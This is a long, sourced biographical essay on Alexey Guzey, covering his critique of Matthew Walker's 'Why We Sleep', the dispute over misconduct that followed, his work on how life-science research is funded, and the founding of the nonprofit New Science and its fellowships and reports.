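# Alexey Guzey: independent essayist, critic of Why We Sleep and founder of New Science

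## From economics in Moscow to independent research, 2014 to 2019

Alexey Guzey is a Russian essayist and researcher who publishes on his website, guzey.com. He became widely known in November 2019 for an essay disputing the science in *Why We Sleep*, Matthew Walker's bestseller, and later founded New Science, a nonprofit that supports basic research outside universities. Most of his work belongs to metascience, the study of how people fund, organise and do science, usually with the aim of improving it. In *2023 updates*, a newsletter to his readers, Guzey (2023) summed up the preceding years as an attempt to improve scientific institutions, followed by a foray into AI.

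Guzey studied at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow between 2014 and 2018. On the résumé he posted online, he lists his degree as a BSc in Economics with a specialisation in Mathematics and Economics, which he probably shortened to "BSc in Mathematics and Economics" in his sleep essay. Nearly all the detail about these years comes from Guzey's own account, in the résumé and his later essays.

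Guzey took courses in neuroscience and evolutionary genomics alongside econometrics and accounting. He also wrote a course book for the compulsory "Mathematics for Economists" class, which he says hundreds of students have used. His thesis was titled *How Our Commitments Slip Away from Us*. In *How Life Sciences Actually Work*, his long 2019 essay on biology research, Guzey recalls that the reviewer found the thesis well written but all its conclusions trivial. Guzey says he won over the panel at the oral defence.

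As a research assistant at the university, he programmed games for economic experiments and helped run the lab's sessions. He also worked on risk preferences under cognitive load, or how willing people are to gamble while a second task occupies their attention. During an internship at the Analytical Center for the Government of Russia, he read about Western development agencies, recommended strategies for monotowns (Russian towns that depend on a single industry or employer), and interviewed experts for a case study of government planning and budgeting. The résumé item closest to his later work is a series of four seminars he organised on the methodology of science and on reproducibility in the social sciences, meaning whether researchers who repeat a study get the same result.

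In January 2018 Guzey applied to master's programmes in neuroscience at LMU Munich and ETH Zurich. In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, he quotes his motivation letter, in which he wrote that he wanted to "understand the way humans learn, make decisions, and how intelligence arises". At the time he believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, was decades away. He gives this as one of his main reasons for turning to biology and the institutions of basic science. His résumé lists no master's degree and has an entry for "Independent Research" in Moscow from August 2018.

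### A blog in place of an institution

Guzey had kept a blog since 2015, and it now gave him some of what a university post gives other researchers, a place to publish and a reason for strangers to answer his emails. He counted more than 430,000 page views in 2019, including those from the first weeks of the sleep essay. In *Why You Should Start a Blog Right Now*, he wrote that the blog had a median of zero visitors a day in its first two years.

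That post is typical of his early advice writing. It reassures readers who suspect they have nothing to say by arguing that a professor who teaches a course says nothing original either, and nobody thinks the course should be cancelled. He says *What Should You Do with Your Life?*, his most popular post up to then, probably contains no original ideas but is useful anyway, because a reader may need to meet a thought many times before acting on it. The tone is chatty and bossy. He tells readers to clear a whole day for writing, urges them in capitals to try a writing app, and appends long quotations from other bloggers. He also complains that academic researchers earn prestige for novelty and so undervalue pointing out which existing papers deserve more attention.

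Guzey treats a published essay as a draft that readers can still change. *How Life Sciences Actually Work* includes a list of corrections, a later note on how his opinion shifted, an email from a lab manager who had read it, and an invitation to get in touch. So readers do some of what referees do for a journal, but only after publication and only if they choose to.

Guzey received money from Emergent Ventures, a programme of small, quickly decided grants that the economist Tyler Cowen runs at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. It is the only funder he thanks in his life sciences essay. In his résumé, Guzey says he also introduced several life scientists to private funders, and that one of the scientists had received money. The Mercatus Center (2018) launched Emergent Ventures with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation, and the programme was still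 naming winners in September 2026, when *Emergent Ventures winners, 59th cohort* (2026) appeared on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution.

The selection method suited Guzey, who had a bachelor's degree and a website. In *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*, Cowen argued that large foundations favour what already works, give too many people a veto and neglect small requests because each one costs so much to process. He proposed having a single judge decide, and expected most projects to fail. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019), applicants sent a short plan with a rough budget and basic biographical details, and Cowen discussed the promising ones with informal advisers before deciding. The median grant was between $10,000 and $25,000. Winners did not have to submit regular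 reports, and those who showed progress could expect more money.

In a questionnaire about research funding, Cowen also said that he avoids advertising, past winners recommend projects to him almost daily, and rejected applicants get no feedback. Marginal Revolution's *Toward a theory of Emergent Ventures* (2021) endorsed an outside account by Tony Kulesa, a biomedical venture capitalist, in which the application focuses on the quality of a person's ideas and filters out credentials.

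Guzey's résumé lists three Emergent Ventures grants for 2019, but Cowen's announcements confirm only one. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, fourth cohort of award recipients* (2019), published in May, describes a travel grant to the Bay Area "for blogging and internet writing", plus work on "systems for improving scientific patronage". Guzey's name does not appear in *The third cohort of Emergent Ventures recipients* (2019), *Emergent Ventures winners, fifth cohort* (2019), or the two lists from early 2020, *Emergent Ventures, sixth cohort* (2020) and *Emergent Ventures winners, seventh cohort* (2020), although Cowen left one winner off the January list as not yet ready to be announced. Cowen may have combined several awards in the May entry, which names more than one purpose, or left the later ones unpublished. No outside source confirms the total of three or the purpose of the other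 two grants.

The résumé also lists six mentions on Marginal Revolution. These show that his work drew attention, but Cowen is behind both the blog and the grants, so the mentions and grants should not count as separate endorsements.

### *How Life Sciences Actually Work*

In August 2019, Guzey published the main product of his first year as an independent researcher, an essay on academic biology. He began with the view, common among people who worry about scientific stagnation, that the field had become slow, timid and short-sighted. His first five conversations confirmed this view, but ten more left him unsure. For the essay, he interviewed "more than 60 people", mostly graduate students, postdocs and principal investigators (heads of laboratories), with some from philanthropies and venture funds. His résumé lists over 100, but that entry extends past August 2019 and may include later conversations,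 so the lower figure is safer for the essay.

Guzey does not explain in the essay how he found these people, how many turned him down or what he asked them. Interviews can reveal practices that no dataset records, such as what scientists really do with a grant, but they are a poor way to learn how common those practices are, and Guzey offers almost no counts. His examples also come largely from rich American institutions (he singles out Harvard, MIT and Stanford for praise), so they may not reflect smaller universities or other countries.

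His best material concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provides most American public funding for biomedical research. Critics call it too risk-averse to fund new ideas. Guzey agrees that it is risk-averse but describes how scientists work around this. A scientist applies with a safe project that already has supporting data, carries it out, and spends the leftover money on a risky idea. The results make the risky idea look safe enough for the next application. Some applicants promise the NIH results from experiments they have already done but not made public. Because the agency dislikes funding methods for their own sake, researchers who want to develop them attach them to a concrete biological question. Guzey concludes that the distortion is real but much smaller than an outsider would expect. His account is plausible and specific, but "much smaller" is his impression,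 since he has no estimate of how much extra work these workarounds take or how many projects never get done.

He makes a similar argument about the age of grant holders. The median first-time winner of an R01, the standard NIH research grant, was 42, and more people over 65 than under 35 held research grants. Guzey thinks these figures are misleading because many able young scientists work in the well-funded labs of older ones, who raise the money and leave them free to do research. A grant recorded under a famous professor's name can therefore pay for a postdoc's idea. This holds only where the professor is hands-off, and elsewhere in the essay Guzey reports that students in big labs often get too little guidance and are sometimes lost.

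A blogger's summary that month, *How Laboratory Biology Works* (2019), took the essay to show that reports of a crisis were much overblown, and highlighted Guzey's failure to find a single potential breakthrough that nobody would fund. But he mostly talked to people still in science, and those whose ideas found no funder are likely to have left. Guzey concedes this in an appendix, naming survivorship bias as a rival explanation and declining to draw firm conclusions about risk-taking. He is less careful in the main text, where the same bias undermines his claims that anyone smart and driven enough will find a way in, and that a person capable of Nobel-level work could get into a great doctoral programme, with funding, in under two years.

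One of Guzey's own examples shows how close a project can come to going unfunded. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden developed expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to make its fine structure easier to map, and nine of his first ten grant applications for it failed. The foundation Open Philanthropy then funded the work, through a chain of contacts that Boyden called largely luck.

The essay is gloomier about careers. Entering a lab takes one principal investigator willing to take a small chance. Staying in science means satisfying grant panels, hiring committees and tenure committees, each less forgiving than that first sponsor. Guzey lists many reasons good researchers fail along the way, including an unfashionable field, poor salesmanship and bad luck with early results. He finds it odd that universities almost never hire two people to run a lab together, given that start-up investors prefer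 teams. He also thinks the largest avoidable loss of talent comes from the lack of a permanent post for people who want to do research without managing others. The lab manager who wrote to him, a single but telling case, agreed after 13 years in such work and a period when one salary had to be funded from half a dozen grants.

In Guzey's account, senior scientists have a great deal of power but less freedom than that power might suggest. Several interviewees described research niches that one group controls almost as a fiefdom. Peer review strengthens this control, because the experts who judge a paper or a grant application are usually the applicant's competitors and can use the ideas they reject. Almost everyone Guzey spoke to disliked peer review. An earlier version of the account quoted the statistician Cosma Shalizi against it, but a reader, Daniel Weissman, pointed out that Shalizi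 thinks peer review is good. Guzey withdrew the quotation and admitted that he had not read the source carefully.

Senior scientists are limited by their own staff. Graduate students and postdocs do the bench work, earn perhaps 25 to 50 per cent of what the market would pay them, and need publications soon to get their next job. A professor who plans twenty years ahead therefore depends on people who have to plan for the next three. Universities add another pressure because they take a share of every grant as overhead, which gives them a reason to hire and protect whoever brings in the most money.

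The essay's boldest claim, that biology is not slowing down, relies least on the interviews. Guzey supports it with a list of advances from Wikipedia, including the first cloned monkeys and a blood test for eight cancers, then reveals that they all date from January 2018. The presentation is clever, but the evidence is weak because several entries are announcements or early results, including a planned clinical trial, and he makes no matching list for an earlier decade. He also says he is undecided on whether science now produces much less for each unit of money and effort, which is what much of the worry about stagnation is about. His optimism therefore covers only total output.

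Guzey is "confident" that between 10 and 50 per cent of papers in good journals are wrong, meaningless or fraudulent, a range he bases on his own knowledge of parts of four fields. The firmest number he cites covers only biology papers containing one easily checked type of image. Elisabeth Bik and colleagues examined more than 20,000 of these papers and found problematic figures in 3.8 per cent, at least half of them with signs of deliberate manipulation. Guzey sees no conflict with his optimism because, he argues, large parts of science were always wrong.

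His recommendations in 2019 were modest. He wanted foundations to seek out scientists instead of waiting for applications, commit to some of them for the long term, and test their own funding methods with randomised trials. He was wary of drastic change because second-order effects could easily spoil it. In a note added in 2021, he wrote that he had since become "quite a bit more pessimistic about the future of academia" and was working on New Science.

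## The essay against Why We Sleep and the replies to it, from 2019

Matthew Walker, a professor of neuroscience and psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Why We Sleep* in September 2017. The book, which he called "a scientifically accurate intervention", combines a survey of sleep research with self-help. Its main message is that people in rich countries sleep too little, which makes them ill and shortens their lives. The New York Times and The Guardian praised it, and Walker went on to give a TED talk and to work for Google as a sleep scientist. Bill Gates recommended the book, although he thought Walker sometimes presented as fact what researchers had not yet clearly shown.

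In his November 2019 essay, *Matthew Walker's "Why We Sleep" Is Riddled with Scientific and Factual Errors*, Guzey compared the book's first chapter with the scientific literature. The chapter is ten pages long and contains less than 4 per cent of the book's words. He spent more than 130 hours on the essay over two months, about half of them editing and checking facts, and estimated that covering the whole book would take him more than 3,000. For nearly every point, he quotes a sentence from Walker, writes "This is false", and sets out what the sources contain.

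### The main charges

Walker wrote that "the shorter your sleep, the shorter your life span", and cited no study for it. Guzey checked the claim against a 2016 meta-analysis by Shen, Wu and Zhang, which pooled 35 cohort studies that each followed a group of people and recorded who died. Mortality was lowest at just under seven hours of sleep a night and rose on both sides, so that people who reported five hours died at about the same rate as people who reported eight. *Imbalanced sleep increases mortality risk by 14–34%* (Ungvari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar U-shaped pattern. Compared with people who slept seven to eight hours, mortality was 14 per cent higher among those who slept less and 34 per cent higher among those who slept nine hours or more.

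Walker's sentence is therefore wrong as a summary of the research. Five Books' page on *Why We Sleep* quotes a narrower version, possibly from a later edition, which applies only to people who sleep less than the recommended seven to nine hours. That version fits the short-sleep side of the curve better, but it still treats an association as a cause.

Walker's claim about cancer is weaker. He wrote, again without a citation, that routinely sleeping less than six or seven hours more than doubles the risk. Guzey cited a 2018 review by Chen and colleagues that pooled 65 studies, with 1,550,524 participants and 86,201 cancer cases, and found no association with either short or long sleep. A doubling of risk should have shown up in that much data, though a small effect might not have, because the large studies rely on self-reported sleep duration and errors in those reports tend to make any real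 association harder to detect.

Walker also wrote that the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared "a sleep loss epidemic throughout industrialized nations", citing a National Geographic documentary in a footnote. Guzey watched the 88-minute film twice and found no mention of the WHO or of a declared epidemic. He also searched the web and found no such declaration from before the book. The claim probably came from a page on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which called insufficient sleep a "public health epidemic" until 2015, when the agency changed "epidemic" to "problem". Walker later accepted that he had confused the two organizations and promised a correction.

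Guzey also cites research on whether people sleep less than they used to, based on time-use surveys, in which people record what they do through the day. Bin, Marshall and Glozier used surveys of 328,018 adults in ten industrialised countries and found that short sleep had become more common in Italy and Norway but less common in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. A British comparison found that people slept 43 minutes longer in 2015 than in 1974. By contrast, *Elevating sleep to a global health priority* (2026) cites a US study in which the share of people with abnormal sleep durations or insomnia symptoms rose from 24 per cent in 2005–2006 to 31 per cent in 2017–2018. That measure includes insomnia, so it can rise without any fall in average sleep. Sleep problems may well have become more common, but Guzey's sources are strong evidence against a general, decades-long loss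 of sleep.

In the chapter's opening paragraph, which AbeBooks reproduces, Walker claims that two-thirds of adults in developed nations fail to get "the recommended eight hours". He attributed the recommendation to the WHO and the National Sleep Foundation. Guzey found no WHO recommendation, and the foundation advises seven to nine hours. In the American figures Guzey uses, about 40 per cent of adults sleep less than seven hours, 25 per cent sleep seven, and 35 per cent sleep eight or more. Walker reaches two-thirds only by counting people who sleep seven hours as falling short. An accurate claim that 40 per cent sleep less than the foundation advises would still have sounded worrying.

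Walker used fatal familial insomnia, a rare inherited brain disease, as evidence that lack of sleep can kill a person. Guzey replies that the disease destroys brain tissue, so no one can attribute the deaths to lost sleep. He is right, but he has not shown his heading's claim that lack of sleep "will not outright kill you". According to the passage he quotes from the *Encyclopedia of Sleep*, sleep loss kills rats when experimenters keep them awake by forced walking.

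The other concerns depression. Walker claimed that thousands of studies had found no biological function that fails to benefit from a good night's sleep, yet doctors sometimes keep depressed patients awake for a night because many feel better afterwards. Walker discusses this treatment in a later chapter and writes that the 60 to 70 per cent who do not respond will feel worse. A 2002 review that Walker had cited in 2009 put the share who got worse at 2 to 7 per cent. This is one of Guzey's strongest findings, because Walker's figure might lead a patient to turn down a useful treatment. But when Guzey quotes Walker's reasons for dismissing the therapy, he replaces the first with an ellipsis. That reason, that the benefit disappears once the patient sleeps, is largely correct. Guzey prints the full passage in an appendix, where fewer readers will see it.

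### The sports-injury graph

The most serious accusation concerns a bar chart in Chapter 6. Olli Haataja, a Finnish fitness blogger, noticed the problem, and Guzey added it to his essay. Walker had adapted the chart from a paper by Milewski and colleagues, *Chronic lack of sleep is associated with increased sports injuries* (2014). The researchers invited athletes aged 12 to 18 at a single school to complete an online survey about their training and sleep, and 112 did so. They compared the answers with the school athletic department's injury records.

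The original chart has five bars, which show how likely athletes who slept five, six, seven, eight and nine hours a night were to have had an injury over 21 months. Injuries become more likely as sleep falls from nine hours to six, then less likely at five. Walker's version leaves out the five-hour bar, so the other four rise steadily as sleep gets shorter. On Joe Rogan's podcast he described the same data as "a perfect linear relationship" and said that athletes who slept five hours had almost 60 per cent more injuries than those who slept nine. Guzey puts the difference in the original chart at about 230 per cent. Walker's spoken figure looks more like carelessness than a wish to exaggerate, because it weakened his own case.

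Some of the bars represent very few athletes. According to Guzey, only six reported sleeping nine hours, and one of them had an injury. Milewski and colleagues do not give these counts in their abstract. A reader of the blog run by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, pointed out that two injuries among twelve athletes would produce a bar of the same height. Gelman replied that Guzey had worked the numbers out, so the figure of six is a reconstruction. If it is correct, one more injury would have doubled the bar's height, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true injury rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 64 per cent, which is too wide to read a trend from the bar.

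Milewski and colleagues based their conclusion on a simpler comparison, in which athletes who slept less than eight hours were 1.7 times as likely to have had an injury as those who slept eight or more. The confidence interval ran from 1.0 (no difference) to 3.0. The likelihood also rose by a factor of 1.4 with each additional school grade. The researchers recorded what the athletes did without assigning them to conditions, so the study cannot by itself show that short sleep caused the injuries. A later meta-analysis, which Milewski co-wrote, also linked lack of sleep to injuries in adolescents. Walker's general point may therefore be right, and the full chart would have supported it almost as well, but the bar he left out was the clearest sign of how limited the data were.

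Walker explained in December 2019 that the original researchers had told him the five-hour group was too small for a robust estimate. A commenter quoted his explanation under Gelman's *“Why we sleep” data manipulation: A smoking gun?* (2019). Gelman answered that the same reasoning would have removed the nine-hour bar, which Walker kept. A small sample would be a good reason to add a warning, or to merge groups as Milewski and colleagues did in their main analysis, but Walker applied the rule only where the data went against him.

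### Weak points in the critique

The best early objections came from a commenter named Phil, who had done a PhD in a sleep laboratory and replied to Gelman's *“Why We Sleep” update* a week after the essay appeared. Phil thought Walker's book sounded like "junky pop science" but called several of Guzey's criticisms tendentious. He argued that confounding makes the mortality curve useless, because illness and depression make some people sleep longer, so long sleepers may die earlier because they are ill. Guzey answered that illness also causes insomnia, which undermines the short-sleep side of the curve just as much. The two largely agreed about the confounding. The curve is enough to show that Walker misreported the research, but it can't be used to determine how long people should sleep.

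Phil and Guzey disagreed about the evidence from animals. Phil cited experiments in which rats died after total sleep deprivation, and argued that mice, flies and humans share much of the brain machinery involved. Guzey considered rodent evidence "weakly suggestive" at most and pointed to a study in which fruit flies lost about 96 per cent of their sleep. The males lived about as long as undisturbed flies, while the females lost 3.5 days from a median lifespan of 41 days. Phil replied that the loss was not small and compared it to the effect of moderate lifelong smoking in people. Guzey then admitted that he had got "a bit carried away" and said that the essay did not claim that long-term sleep loss was harmless, because he could not defend that claim.

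The essay originally ended by saying that anyone who felt good on five to eight hours of sleep was "basically fine". Several readers pointed out that this relied on the same correlational studies Guzey had told them not to use for causal claims. He withdrew the line, printed the old wording in a correction, and wrote instead that nobody knows the best amount of sleep for long-term health.

A related argument remains in an appendix, where Guzey suggests that people who sleep only six hours may have the lowest mortality. He cites a study in which Lauderdale and colleagues compared reported sleep with recordings from wrist monitors. The correlation was only 0.47, and people who slept six hours overestimated their sleep by about 48 minutes on average. Since mortality was lowest among people who reported just under seven hours, Guzey subtracts the overestimate and gets about six.

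Merijn van de Laar, a reader, wrote to Guzey about another study, in which normal sleepers with an average age of 58.5 did not overestimate their sleep, and suggested that age might explain the difference. Guzey published the message but did not change his argument. The objection matters because older people account for most of the deaths in mortality studies. Lauderdale and colleagues also reported a correlation of just 0.06 among people in fair or poor health, so these people's answers were almost unrelated to how long they slept. Shifting the whole curve by a single average is guesswork when the errors vary so much between groups.

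Guzey's choice of a single chapter is easier to defend, because working through it in order kept him from hunting across the book for its worst sentences. But authors are most likely to make sweeping claims without references in an opening chapter, and Guzey lists its "five most egregious" errors without counting every claim he checked, so his essay can't be used to calculate an error rate for the book. His additions from Chapters 6 and 8 show that the problems continue, although several came from readers who were looking for mistakes, which reintroduces the selection he had tried to avoid. One of his own additions is that Walker describes a Japanese study of 2,282 workers as having "over 4,000". When Guzey answers objections about sleep and learning, he admits that he has not investigated the subject and asks whether there is any reason to expect Walker to be more accurate there. This gives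 readers grounds for suspicion but does not refute Walker's claims about learning.

He is also quick to claim that the book causes harm. He calculates that someone who needs seven hours of sleep but spends eight in bed from age 20 to 75 will waste more than 20,000 hours, but this assumes the extra hour does no good. His better evidence comes from clinicians. Daniel Erichsen, a sleep doctor in Oregon, wrote that many of his patients had developed severe anxiety about sleep and insomnia, and that he and colleagues regularly discussed people who had slept well until they read the book. A sleep coach and a British clinic gave similar accounts. These reports make the harm believable, but they don't show how common it was or how many other readers slept better.

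### The dispute over misconduct

Gelman, who would later advise New Science, wrote about the essay repeatedly. At first he admitted that he had not read Walker's book and knew nothing about sleep research, and said he would gladly read a rebuttal. When a week passed without a convincing one, he took that as a sign that Guzey had made no obvious mistakes. His tone changed when he wrote about the graph. He argued that the missing bar met the NIH's definition of falsification, which includes omitting data so that the research record becomes inaccurate. The NIH does not count honest error or differences of opinion as misconduct, but Gelman said he found it hard to see how the omission could have happened without intent.

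The two men then wrote *Statistics as squid ink* (Gelman and Guzey, 2020) for the statistics magazine *Chance*, in which they called the graph "falsification". They allowed that a copy editor might have made the mistake but thought this very unlikely, given the book's other errors. Most of the article is about why prominent people keep supporting such work. They suggest loyalty to colleagues, fear of retaliation, and a liking for the story that discourages a close look at the evidence. They also write that they knew of no sleep scientist who had warned the public. A letter in Guzey's essay helps explain why. Its writer, a researcher with more than 40 years in the field, had bought the book to review it and found so many falsehoods that he did not know where to start.

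Walker never answered Guzey by name. In December 2019 he published a post on a new WordPress site, replying to "questions from readers". Guzey complained that it neither stated his points nor dealt with them directly. The post contained Walker's explanation of the graph and his admission about the WHO.

Yngve Hoiseth, a software developer who had given copies of the book to friends and family, took the matter to the university. Gelman (2020) published their correspondence in *“Why We Sleep — a tale of institutional failure”*. Berkeley had held an inquiry, led by another professor, and spoken to Walker. It concluded that the missing bar "did not alter the findings in an appreciable way" and that Walker had not removed it to change the results. According to Guzey, the official position was that all the problems he found were "minor". Hoiseth objected that the university's own policy covers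 omitted data, and the official ended the correspondence, citing the crisis of March 2020.

The published exchange contains no explanation of how the inquiry established Walker's intent, on which a finding of misconduct largely depends. Gelman said he could have respected a finding of minor misconduct, but the university had found no misconduct. One of Gelman's readers defended Walker by arguing that a popular book is not a research paper. Guzey had anticipated this argument, pointing out that by 2019 Google Scholar listed more than 100 works that cited the book and that Walker had cited it in two of his own journal articles.

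One of those articles led to the only formal correction in the scientific literature. In August 2019 Walker published an essay in *Neuron*, and Guzey noticed that much of its text matched a piece Walker had published in *The Lancet* the year before. The essay was retracted, and the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, gives the reason as the reuse of "several verbatim paragraphs". The retraction was for duplicate publication and has no bearing on whether the science was right. Both articles also repeat the book's mistaken claim that rested junior doctors make "400 to 600 percent fewer" diagnostic errors, which is impossible because no count can fall by more than 100 per cent. Reviewers and editors at two leading journals had let the error through.

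### Four hours a night, and *Theses on Sleep*

In 2020 Guzey tested short sleep on himself by sleeping four hours a night for two weeks instead of his usual seven to eight. He pre-registered the experiment, publishing his plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He measured his performance with a reaction-time test of sustained attention, sections of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and a custom scenario in a shooting game, and found no effect on any of them.

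The result is weak evidence about other people. Guzey tested only himself, a young man who knew which condition he was in and had already argued in public that the dangers of short sleep were exaggerated. Practice could have hidden a decline in his scores, two weeks is too short to reveal slow damage to health, and a test on one person can easily miss a moderate effect. He also reported that he was often sleepy and played video games to stay alert, so the short nights did affect him, even if his scores did not fall.

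In *Theses on Sleep* (2022) he went much further than he had in 2019. He questioned whether adults need seven hours of sleep, argued that occasional sleep deprivation can be good for people, and claimed that sleeping one or two hours less each night does no long-term harm. Much of the argument compares sleep to food. He says that feeling sleepy, like feeling hungry, is normal, and that comfortable modern beds tempt people to oversleep much as modern food tempts them to overeat. He had made this comparison in an appendix to the *Why We Sleep* essay, where he called it a guess. Weak evidence that short sleep is harmful does not show that it is safe, and the claim of no long-term harm is close to the position he had told Phil he could not defend.

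Natália Mendonça replied the same year with *Counter-theses on Sleep*, a long post disputing Guzey's reading of the research. In the discussion of his essay, Guzey said the evidence for his theses varied enormously but he was convinced of each one. He added that he did not expect his analogies to convince anyone else. A reader answered that an essay full of data, citations and self-experiments was plainly meant to persuade.

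## New Science, from 2021

In 2021 Guzey, who had been writing about scientific institutions, set out to build one. He founded New Science as a Massachusetts nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status, which lets American donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Jarvis (2021) interviewed him about it that July for the podcast episode *New Science with Alexey Guzey*. That autumn he received an American visa for people of extraordinary ability, moved to Boston and became executive director.

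### The problem and the plan

Biologists in the United States normally complete a doctorate and one or two postdoctoral posts, then find a university job, before asking the NIH to fund their own ideas. Until then they need a senior scientist's money and consent. The Atlantic's *Silicon Valley's New Obsession* (2022), which profiled New Science alongside two much larger ventures, compared this to making Steve Jobs spend about 20 years on degrees and junior jobs before he could start a company. The magazine reported that scientists under 35 received less than 5 per cent of federal funding. A congressional committee shared this worry, noting that investigators over 65 receive more than twice as many R01 grants as those under 36, according to text reproduced by the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding.

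Guzey himself had argued in 2019 that such figures are misleading, because many young scientists pursue their own ideas on an older professor's grant. New Science makes sense only if too few young scientists have that freedom, or if professors can withdraw it too easily.

New Science says on its home page that it plans, over the "next several decades", to help create a network of basic research institutes that do not depend on universities or the NIH and do not take their culture from academia. It wants to attract academics who cannot work on certain problems where they are, and people who would never have chosen an academic career. In a newsletter, New Science (2021) argued on economic grounds that existing support leaves a gap, because university labs run by a single principal investigator suit only some kinds of research and investors avoid risky work whose rewards they cannot capture.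 It also asked readers what they would study with 5 to 15 years of funding for an institute of 50 to 500 people.

Fellowships were to come first. Guzey, in *November/December 2021 updates*, expected to start building New Science's own scientific infrastructure in about 2023.

New Science (2021) had raised more than $1.5 million by December 2021. It named as its main sources Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. The fund awarded $500,000, and an anonymous donor gave $200,000.

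New Science had nine advisers. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard and MIT, was the best-known biologist among them, and Raymond Tonsing, a venture capitalist, had been an early supporter. Several others already knew Guzey's work. Cowen had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures and was also New Science's first funder. Gelman had publicised the sleep essay and written an article with Guzey. Tony Kulesa had written the account of Emergent Ventures that was endorsed on Cowen's blog. People who had backed Guzey before were willing to do so again, which is weaker evidence than approval from nine strangers would have been.

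### Fellowships

New Science made its first grant in the autumn of 2021, to Adam Strandberg, who had been studying biology on his own for several years. Ethan Garner, who ran a lab at Harvard, was willing to let Strandberg do independent work there if he could find money to live on. New Science paid for three months.

New Science's 2022 summer fellowship brought a group of early-career scientists to Boston for 12 weeks to work on their own risky ideas in the life sciences. Each received a stipend of $6,000 a month and $5,000 a month for project costs, or about $33,000 over three months. New Science also provided lab space, help from staff, $2,000 a month for each child, and up to $25,000 in computing credits. Mentors could advise the fellows but not direct them. New Science thought the programme would best suit people with three to six years of research experience. It expected fellows to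 publish a proof of concept, or a clear sign that the idea would not work, within the three months.

New Science had room for up to ten fellows and took six, according to the summary of its tax filing on Cause IQ, a database of American nonprofits. New Science's home page names five. Among them, Avadhoot Jadhav worked on virology and synthetic biology, Diana Leung on how cells communicate and adapt, Katherine Xiang on protein sequencing, and Riley Stockard on synthetic biology.

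The fifth, Kian Faizi, chose the most ambitious project. About 1.5 billion years ago a larger cell engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium, whose descendants became chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. Over time, chloroplasts lost many of their genes to the host and can no longer live alone. In *Reversing 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution*, Faizi proposed returning those genes until a chloroplast could survive by itself. During the fellowship he used established methods to isolate chloroplasts from a green alga, then varied the chemicals around them to see what kept their metabolism going. By September 2022 he was testing an existing way to insert DNA, but had not yet compiled the list of genes to move. This was useful groundwork, but well short of the proof of concept New Science had hoped for. Twelve weeks and $15,000 in project money were unlikely to be enough to settle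 whether a chloroplast could live alone. Faizi also recalls that in the 1920s the biologist Ivan Wallin claimed to have grown mitochondria, which also descend from bacteria, outside cells, and that nobody could reproduce the result.

New Science (2022) offered a one-year fellowship starting in September, with an $80,000 stipend, $100,000 for project costs and lab space at The Engine, a Boston-area building. This came to $180,000 per person before lab space, more than five times the cost of a summer place. The home page lists two one-year fellows, both students at Stanford. Julie Chen, an undergraduate, studied how chemical marks on DNA affect ageing, and Scott Berger, a graduate student, worked on how multicellular life evolved.

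Much of the money passed through the institutions that New Science hoped to do without. Grantable's *New Science Research Inc*, a profile based on the organisation's tax filings, lists seven grants for research fellowships in 2022, worth $529,565. The largest went to Stanford ($141,000) and Brigham and Women's Hospital ($130,000), and the rest to the Arc Institute, Boston Children's Hospital, Berkeley, Harvard and the Broad Institute. Only Arc, which received $100,000, belonged to the new generation of research institutes. This fits a plan that began with fellowships, since New Science had no laboratories of its own and its fellows still needed a host.

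### Reports on the NIH and on software

New Science also published research about science. The longest piece was Matt Faherty's report on the NIH, published in April 2022 with funding from Emergent Ventures. According to New Science (2022), the report was 33,000 words long and drew on months of research and dozens of interviews.

Faherty's main finding was that the NIH favours conservative research. He attributed this to institutional inertia, fear of losing support in Congress, and pressure from scientists who benefit from the present system. He was especially critical of study sections, the panels of scientists who review grant applications. These panels varied a great deal, but many suffered from groupthink, arbitrary criteria and political manoeuvring. The NIH had resisted reform, and its internal review board had been inactive since 2015.

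One of Faherty's interviewees was a scientist who had held NIH grants for more than forty years and advised one of its institutes. Study sections twice turned the scientist down because the lab was not already using the proposed technology and so had no preliminary data. A nonprofit later approved a one-page application for more money than the scientist had expected, and the scientist called the results "transformational". Faherty also reported that the application process takes 6 to 14 months, and that the ten largest recipients received $6.5 billion in 2020, or 22 per cent of the money the NIH gives to outside researchers. Some interviewees thought the system worked against "super nerds", who are good at science but bad at cultivating colleagues and timing applications.

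Like Guzey's 2019 essay on the life sciences, the report is based on interviews, so it cannot establish how many good projects the panels reject. In Marginal Revolution's *How can we improve the NIH?* (2022), Cowen called the report "by far the best piece written on the NIH" and noted that many respondents feared for their careers. Cowen had a stake in the report because he funded it and was an adviser to its publisher.

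A more detailed reply came from the blog Nintil, whose author called the report excellent and agreed that the NIH is irreplaceable for now but needs reform and competition. The author suggested that Faherty next ask scientists which specific projects the NIH would refuse and why, since agreeing that an agency is timid does not show what it fails to fund. The author also asked for figures on individual researchers as well as universities, and pointed out that the bias against awkward scientists already existed in the 1940s and 1950s, when the Rockefeller Foundation avoided difficult people, including a leading expert on oak genetics who did not take baths. Scientists have also found ways around many of the NIH's rules, so the system may waste less than a list of its faults suggests. Guzey had reached much the same view in 2019.

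Elliot Hershberg, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote the other main report, *How Software in the Life Sciences Actually Works (And Doesn’t Work)* (2022). It started from a projection that genomics would need up to 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of storage a day within a decade. Hershberg found that academic labs write most of the software biologists use but have little money to maintain it. They also have little incentive, because they earn credit for the paper that announces a program and almost none for fixing it later. As a result, many tools become unusable.

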